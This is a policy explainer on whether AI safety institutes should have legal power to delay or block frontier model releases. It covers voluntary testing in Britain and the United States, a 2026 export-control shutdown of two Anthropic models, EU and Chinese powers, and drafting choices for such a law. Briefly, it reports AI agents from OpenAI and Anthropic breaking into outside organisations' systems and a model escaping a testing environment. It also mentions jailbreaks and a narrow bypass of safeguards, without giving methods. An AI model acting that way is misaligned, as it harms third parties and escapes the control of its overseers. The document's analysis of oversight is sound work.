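# Should AI safety institutes have legal power to delay or block frontier model deployment?

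## What AI safety institutes can do now, and what voluntary testing has delivered

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators often define these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and 10^25 FLOP is a common legal threshold. Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company that built it. Use by the company's own staff is called internal deployment and usually starts earlier.

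Since late 2023, Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They do this mostly by agreement with developers. Campaigners, some legislators and, since June 2026, the developer Anthropic want a public body to have the power to block, meaning legal authority to delay, forbid or reverse a deployment without the company's agreement. Others would keep testing voluntary, or make it compulsory but leave the release decision to the company.

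A pre-deployment test examines a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before release. The developer gives testers access to a finished or nearly finished model. The testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or answering questions about pathogens, and compare its scores with those of earlier models or human experts. They also try to bypass the safeguards meant to make it refuse harmful requests. An institute can then advise the developer by sharing its findings and suggesting fixes, but it would need a statute or other legal authority to forbid a release, and neither the British nor the American institute has that authority.

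### Bletchley and the two first institutes

Britain moved first. Its government created a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The last change came with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with executives of the main AI companies, endorsed a role for governments in testing models before and after deployment, as set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies that agreed to "deepen" access to their models before release included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Elon Musk's xAI joined the general statement but is not on the magazine's list.

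The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It acknowledged that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards work. It argued for a public tester because outsiders could not verify companies' tests of their own systems, and because only governments hold the secret knowledge that some national security tests require. The paper named four areas for early work: abilities that help criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society (including bias), the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over AI systems.

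techUK (2024), a British trade association for technology firms, described the working arrangements a few months later. UK AISI would keep its methods confidential, so that nobody could prepare a model for the test, and would publish only selected results. It meant its findings as early warnings.

The American institute (US AISI) grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The government placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on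 research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI.

NIST announced no minimum testing period, no duty on the companies to act on the feedback, and no right to hold back a release. The US Congressional Research Service later noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier companies.

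### What the tests found

The two institutes soon published joint results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The testers measured each model's abilities in biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, and compared them with those of earlier models. o1 solved 45% of a set of public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models. The testers also attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) got past them in most cases. The tests took place before deployment, but the institutes published the results four weeks after Anthropic released its model and about two weeks after OpenAI released o1. Neither report included a judgment on whether the company should have released its model.

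UK AISI has the longer record. It is large for a body of this kind, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to its parent department's annual report, cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the purpose is to find weaknesses together with developers and fix them "before they are widely used", in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

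The number of weaknesses found does not show how many were repaired. In February 2025, fifteen months after the institute's founding, the technology secretary said that every model the institute had tested was still vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. The safeguards may have improved, since they can become much harder to break without becoming unbreakable. But this meant that companies were releasing models with safeguards that government testers knew how to defeat, and the testers could only tell the companies about it.

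### The renamings of 2025

That technology secretary was Peter Kyle, speaking at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, where he renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change", while his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These statements are not quite consistent, because the institute's founding list of things to evaluate included biased outputs. *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, in The Independent, reported objections from specialists including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society. The AI Security Institute continued its work on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and gained a team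 on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office.

Kyle said of the institute's testing in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*: "It's not a barrier to market access. Not a blocker to innovation." He also told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and to share the results with allies instead of the public.

The American change went further in tone. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack, biosecurity and chemical weapons.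 Its new tasks were to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in them, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing from the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and international competition. The task list supports MacKenzie on the testing and Carvao on its purpose. Both changes were easy to make, since a minister announced each in a day. That may be the more useful lesson for anyone considering giving an institute a veto, because an institute with the power to block deployment would need to be harder to change.

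### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers give the American government early access to models that could hack (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The review covers only cyber abilities. Officials build a classified benchmark of those abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before showing the model to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure and need time to strengthen their defences. The government and the developer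 choose those partners together.

Each "may" in that description means the step is optional. The review period lasts at most 30 days, according to Tech Times's *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), and a company can release its model without waiting for the period to end or for the testers to finish. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, so the maximum was cut by two thirds before the scheme began. How much testers can learn in a month depends on the model and on what they are looking for.

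Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", under which a developer would need prior permission to train or release a model. It does not ban such a requirement, so Congress could still create one by statute. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already hold under other laws, and in the same month the administration made Anthropic shut off access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

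A White House request can influence developers even when the government claims no veto. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. That is formally correct, but a developer in OpenAI's position would have found it hard to tell whether the request was a condition of release, and no published rule set out when officials could make such a request or how a company might contest it.

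The agencies finished their testing framework on time in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but the White House had still not released it more than a month later (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not check what the companies had agreed to or what would happen after a bad result. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists also objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside validation, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. It proposed using federally funded research centres as assessors, which already hold security clearances and take no money from developers. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

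The arrangement also limits what CAISI can tell the public. Its job since 2025 has been to lead unclassified evaluations, but the benchmark that now matters most for cyber abilities is classified and belongs to the NSA. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role in its design and no named role in deciding which models qualify. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". CAISI still publishes some work of its own. In July 2026 it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which they found less capable at cyberattack than the leading closed American models. The public will see the classified benchmark's results for those American models only if officials choose to release them.

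### The request to put American testers first

UK AISI's access had always depended on the companies' goodwill, and in September 2026 it turned out to depend on the US government's as well. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that UK AISI had been absent from the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and mentioned coordination with the US government on wider access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

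On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Most later coverage is based on this report, including the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). However, Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official separately confirmed the account to Bloomberg the next day. Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and defended the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies".

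On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, added that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's model, since the press had reported its absence from London more than a month before the reversal. The Reuters story also mentions a small step towards compulsion in the United States. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

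### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count about ten other countries with bodies like Britain's. Singapore set one up at about the same time as Britain and the United States. Japan, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024. Japan's institute mainly writes guidance on how to evaluate AI systems and test them with simulated attacks, Canada's puts much of its effort into funding research, and those of South Korea and Singapore test models and develop testing methods. The institutes work together in a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run trial tests together and compare methods, and they met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common good practice for evaluations. Neither the institutes nor the network can stop a release.

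### Cooperation without compulsion

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. Britain had a working team of testers within months of Bletchley, without a statute, and that team has since found dozens of weaknesses in models that developers were about to sell. Kyle's assurance that testing is no barrier to the market arguably encouraged companies to cooperate, because a company has less reason to hide problems from a tester that cannot punish it. Tech Times suggests that developers who take part in federal testing could also gain credibility with banks, hospitals and defence contractors. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the June order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

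Critics answer that the companies have mostly cooperated while they had little to lose by it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary scheme can leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the danger. The first of these nearly happened in September, for reasons unrelated to safety in Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire UK AISI, conclude that it can no longer assume it will get privileged access, and that only legislation would let it compel a company to share a model.

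The September episode is good evidence for a right of access and much weaker evidence for a power to block. UK AISI could not get access to a model, and a duty to submit models for testing would address that, although even under a British statute the companies would have faced conflicting demands from the British government and the White House. The case for a veto needs an example in which an institute found a serious danger and advised the developer to wait, but the developer released the model anyway. No such case appears to be public. The institutes keep most of their findings confidential, so the public would probably not know if a developer had ignored such a warning. The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that advice has been enough, though supporters of voluntary testing may cite it.

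## Laws that already let a government stop a model

Where a safety institute can only advise, other parts of government can sometimes forbid a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a law written for exports to force two of the world's most capable models offline in a single evening. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use its power to restrict or recall models. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they open a service to the public. Britain has no comparable power.

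### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to block such work, and provided Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

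Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of the finding and asked Anthropic to act. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. But a source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

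At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that tested the connection every minute or so. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it failed at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

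### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

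Neither ground fits the case well. The second concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. A more basic problem is that users never received the model. They typed requests and got answers, while the model's trained parameters stayed on servers under Anthropic's control. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

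The government has arguments for treating access to a model as an export. Rozenshtein points out that export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access slowly transfers the technology, because users can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. The essay finds this a stretch, since existing rules exempt compiled software even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein is more generous and calls the legal framework plausible on its face.

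Emergency powers would have been no safer legally. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used it to stop the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers. A separate emergency order on information technology was designed for imports. Export law also exempts software that is already widely disseminated, so a letter like Lutnick's would probably come too late once a developer had published an open-weight model's parameters.

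No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A developer that sued would have limited grounds, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. The developer would have to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that they misjudged the evidence.

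### Reasons given and withheld

Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It complied but objected that the same standard, applied to every developer, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, and said this order did not follow such a process.

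Anthropic's later tests suggested that the danger was smaller than officials feared. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic was not a neutral judge, and officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the model's full cyber abilities.

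On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations supported the order, whether officials had judged other models by the same standard, what would restore access, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was needed for the kind of letter the department had issued.

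### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

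In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. By the company's figures, it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, faster warnings about serious bypasses, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. No published document makes these promises a condition of the model's return. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A licensing authority would use that wording, but the executive order of 2 June had kept government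 review voluntary.

CAISI, the American institute, served as technical adviser, but the decision belonged to the Commerce Secretary. When asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which sits in another part of the same department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of this verdict from Anthropic, the company under investigation. The order could still have been right, because a safeguard can be strong overall and have one serious hole.

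### What a stop order without a standard does

Officials had reason to take a hole in the safeguards seriously, since Anthropic itself had said in April that an earlier Mythos model was too risky to distribute widely. They say they first asked for a voluntary fix. If the bypass had been as grave as Sacks believed, a months-long consultation would have left it open to hundreds of millions of users. The letter worked immediately, the department could reverse it, and the safeguards were tighter afterwards. Officials also had few milder options. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the government's reliance on blunt tools on the lack of a trusted evaluation process and proportionate remedies.

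Most of the harm came from the lack of a standard. Anthropic could not know in advance how resistant to bypasses its model had to be, and its competitors could not tell whether their own models would pass. The order also cut off access for foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped with the repair. The public could not rule out a political motive, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A published test applied to every developer would have made that suspicion easier to address.

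The order is no longer in force, but the threat of government action remains. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path, which puts considerable pressure on them to follow it. In November 2026 the bureau issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which tightened controls on chips and formally withdrew the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation that had covered model weights but was never enforced. The department can still use private letters, but it no longer has that published rule. California's SB 53 and similar state laws require developers to disclose safety practices and incidents, but do not let any official block a release.

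### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance who may stop a model and on what grounds. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. It is the closest equivalent to a safety institute with the power to block models, because it can both examine a model and act on the results.

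According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex allows it to ask for source code, model weights and as much access as the developer's employees have, and to make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

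If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply or reduce the risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may start with a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding instead of taking further action. A developer that ignores a measure faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU courts.

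A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but does not have to wait for an evaluation or approval before releasing it. The office can act quickly after release if it already has the evidence. If it must first request documents, a dangerous model could be in use for months before an order arrives. A recall of an open-weight model would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

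The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the date for general-purpose models, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

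The Commission has used the first of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent formal information requests to developers on 24 August. The Commission soon announced that more than 30 companies had received them. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, a journalist asked on 11 September whether the act was any use. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating both companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. This doubt is serious for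 anyone drafting a similar law, because the act's duties apply to models placed on the market, and a model in internal testing may not be one.

The Commission has not announced any order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. One reason may be staffing, since the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has also said it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

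### China's assessment before release

China requires clearance before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require any public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These requirements cover most public chatbots. The company tests its model, or pays someone to, and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the national office decides. Filing works much like a licence, because the service cannot lawfully open without it. The measures create no special appeal, so a company that fails will usually change its model and try again. Officials can also suspend a service after it opens. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

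China's current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. To discourage models from refusing everything, the standard also requires a third bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300.

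The listed risks begin with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or damage to the country's image. They also include discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of privacy and other personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The system mainly screens for unlawful or politically unwelcome text. It does not measure how much a model could help an expert make a biological weapon, or whether the model would evade human control, so a model with dangerous abilities could pass. China's system shows that a government can run a compulsory check with published pass marks, which Anthropic would have welcomed in June. It is poor evidence that such a check can catch catastrophic risks, because it was not designed to detect them.

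### Britain's unfinished legislation

The British government planned to make testing compulsory but let the plan lapse without introducing a bill. In the King's Speech of July 2024, it promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models, and ministers later spoke of turning the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the security of essential services and their suppliers, gained a clause on AI in October 2026, but the clause gives officials no power until the bill becomes law.

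On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, and he has indicated that shared international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in December. A Commons committee had called for such a bill in September. A practical argument for agreeing on principles first is that the leading developers are mostly American, and Britain has already seen how easily Washington can interrupt its access to their models. But principles don't bind developers, and Burnham has not set a date for a law that would.

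## Choices in drafting a power to delay or block

Early proposals for a power to block centred on licensing, which makes training or release depend on prior permission. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the academic case for considering it. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and copies can spread quickly. They expected self-regulation to be too weak, and said a government could enforce safety standards by empowering an authority to penalise companies that break them, or by licensing the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development. They did not choose between these options and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

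The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on dangerous technologies, would put the burden of proof on developers. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, its 2023 open letter with Encode Justice to members of Congress, called for federal licences that developers could get only by demonstrating that their systems were safe and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) added that developers should have to convince experts appointed by the government, and called for an immediate pause on systems that fell short. In October 2025 the institute went further, organising a public statement that asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it.

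OpenAI also favoured licensing at first. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. By March 2025 the company was asking the White House for a voluntary partnership and for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, partly returned to the company's earlier position. It proposed requiring developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and OpenAI still wanted preemption.

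Anthropic moved towards supporting stronger rules. In 2025 it supported state disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could easily have missed them. That changed with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software. He now argued that governments should treat frontier models like aircraft, and block or reverse the release of any that fail to meet high safety standards.

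US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing in 2023 but introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. As introduced, it would require developers to put models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP through a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but developers would not need a good test result to release a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, the draft includes incident reporting and implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called many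 of the draft's provisions thoughtful in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said a power to block would go beyond anything then proposed in Congress.

### Which developers and models to cover

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) would cover models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These financial thresholds would exempt universities and most start-ups, but also a newcomer that trained a dangerous model before it had much revenue.

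Compute is very useful as a threshold because a developer knows the figure before training starts. A training licence needs such a measure, because nobody can test a model before it exists. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, therefore proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* that developers need a licence to train models above 10^25 FLOP.

But better data and methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out. The Future of Life Institute would therefore apply its rules when a model crosses either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. ControlAI would ban certain abilities, such as unauthorised self-replication, in models of any size. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary and would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year. OpenAI's blueprint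 gives no figure and refers only to the "most capable" models, so a growing company cannot tell when it will need a CAISI evaluation.

### Who tests

Anthropic proposes that each developer regularly engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, get access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review noting any disagreements with the company. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature market of such evaluators and that companies might shop around for a lenient one. It suggests remedies including official ratings, pooled funding, and random assignment in high-stakes cases. OpenAI proposes that CAISI test models before release and that private assessors certified by CAISI periodically check matters such as security and internal deployment.

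Khan questions the need for private assessors. Governments usually turn to them when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the company it assesses, and could work more closely with classified data on weapons and cyberattacks. It would still have to hire people from the same few laboratories, at lower pay, so Khan asks for rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

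Another weakness of private evaluators is that the developer can influence what they publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's work on the company (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic's framework would permit redactions for trade secrets and security but let the evaluator say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

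Government testing looks like the better default for cyber and biological risks, where the secret knowledge matters most, because there are so few developers to cover. The law should also settle who writes the tests, whoever runs them. Khan warns that if developers help design CAISI's benchmarks and also supply the measurements, they will largely decide what counts as dangerous.

### Who decides

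ControlAI proposes turning the American institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would serve staggered terms, and an expert board could order a dangerous model shut down. This would put people who understand the tests close to the decision, and no single minister could remake the body in a day, as one did in 2025.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI safety. The committee wants a regulator separate from UK AISI to hold these powers, to protect the company cooperation and the ability to attract talent that UK AISI has relied on. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for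 their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It complained that UK AISI finds risks but has no connection to anyone who can act on them.

Separating the tester from the regulator solves that problem only if the tester must pass serious findings to the regulator, and a company that knows this will be less frank with the tester. Any scheme with a power to block will probably make companies somewhat less frank. Separation at least lets testers continue their research and informal advice without also enforcing the rules.

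A court could decide instead, which Anthropic's June framework offers as an option. Its October draft bill requires it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. The Commerce Department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other department or agency could suspend the model. A judge is harder to pressure than an official and must hear the company, but will need time and technical help. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, having lost two models to a Commerce Department letter in June. The bill would therefore need to say whether the department could still use export controls to bypass the judge.

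OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release a model but require it to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Khan sees value in not placing a single government censor between a company and its release. But that leaves only embarrassment and liability to deter a dangerous release, and neither can undo a catastrophe.

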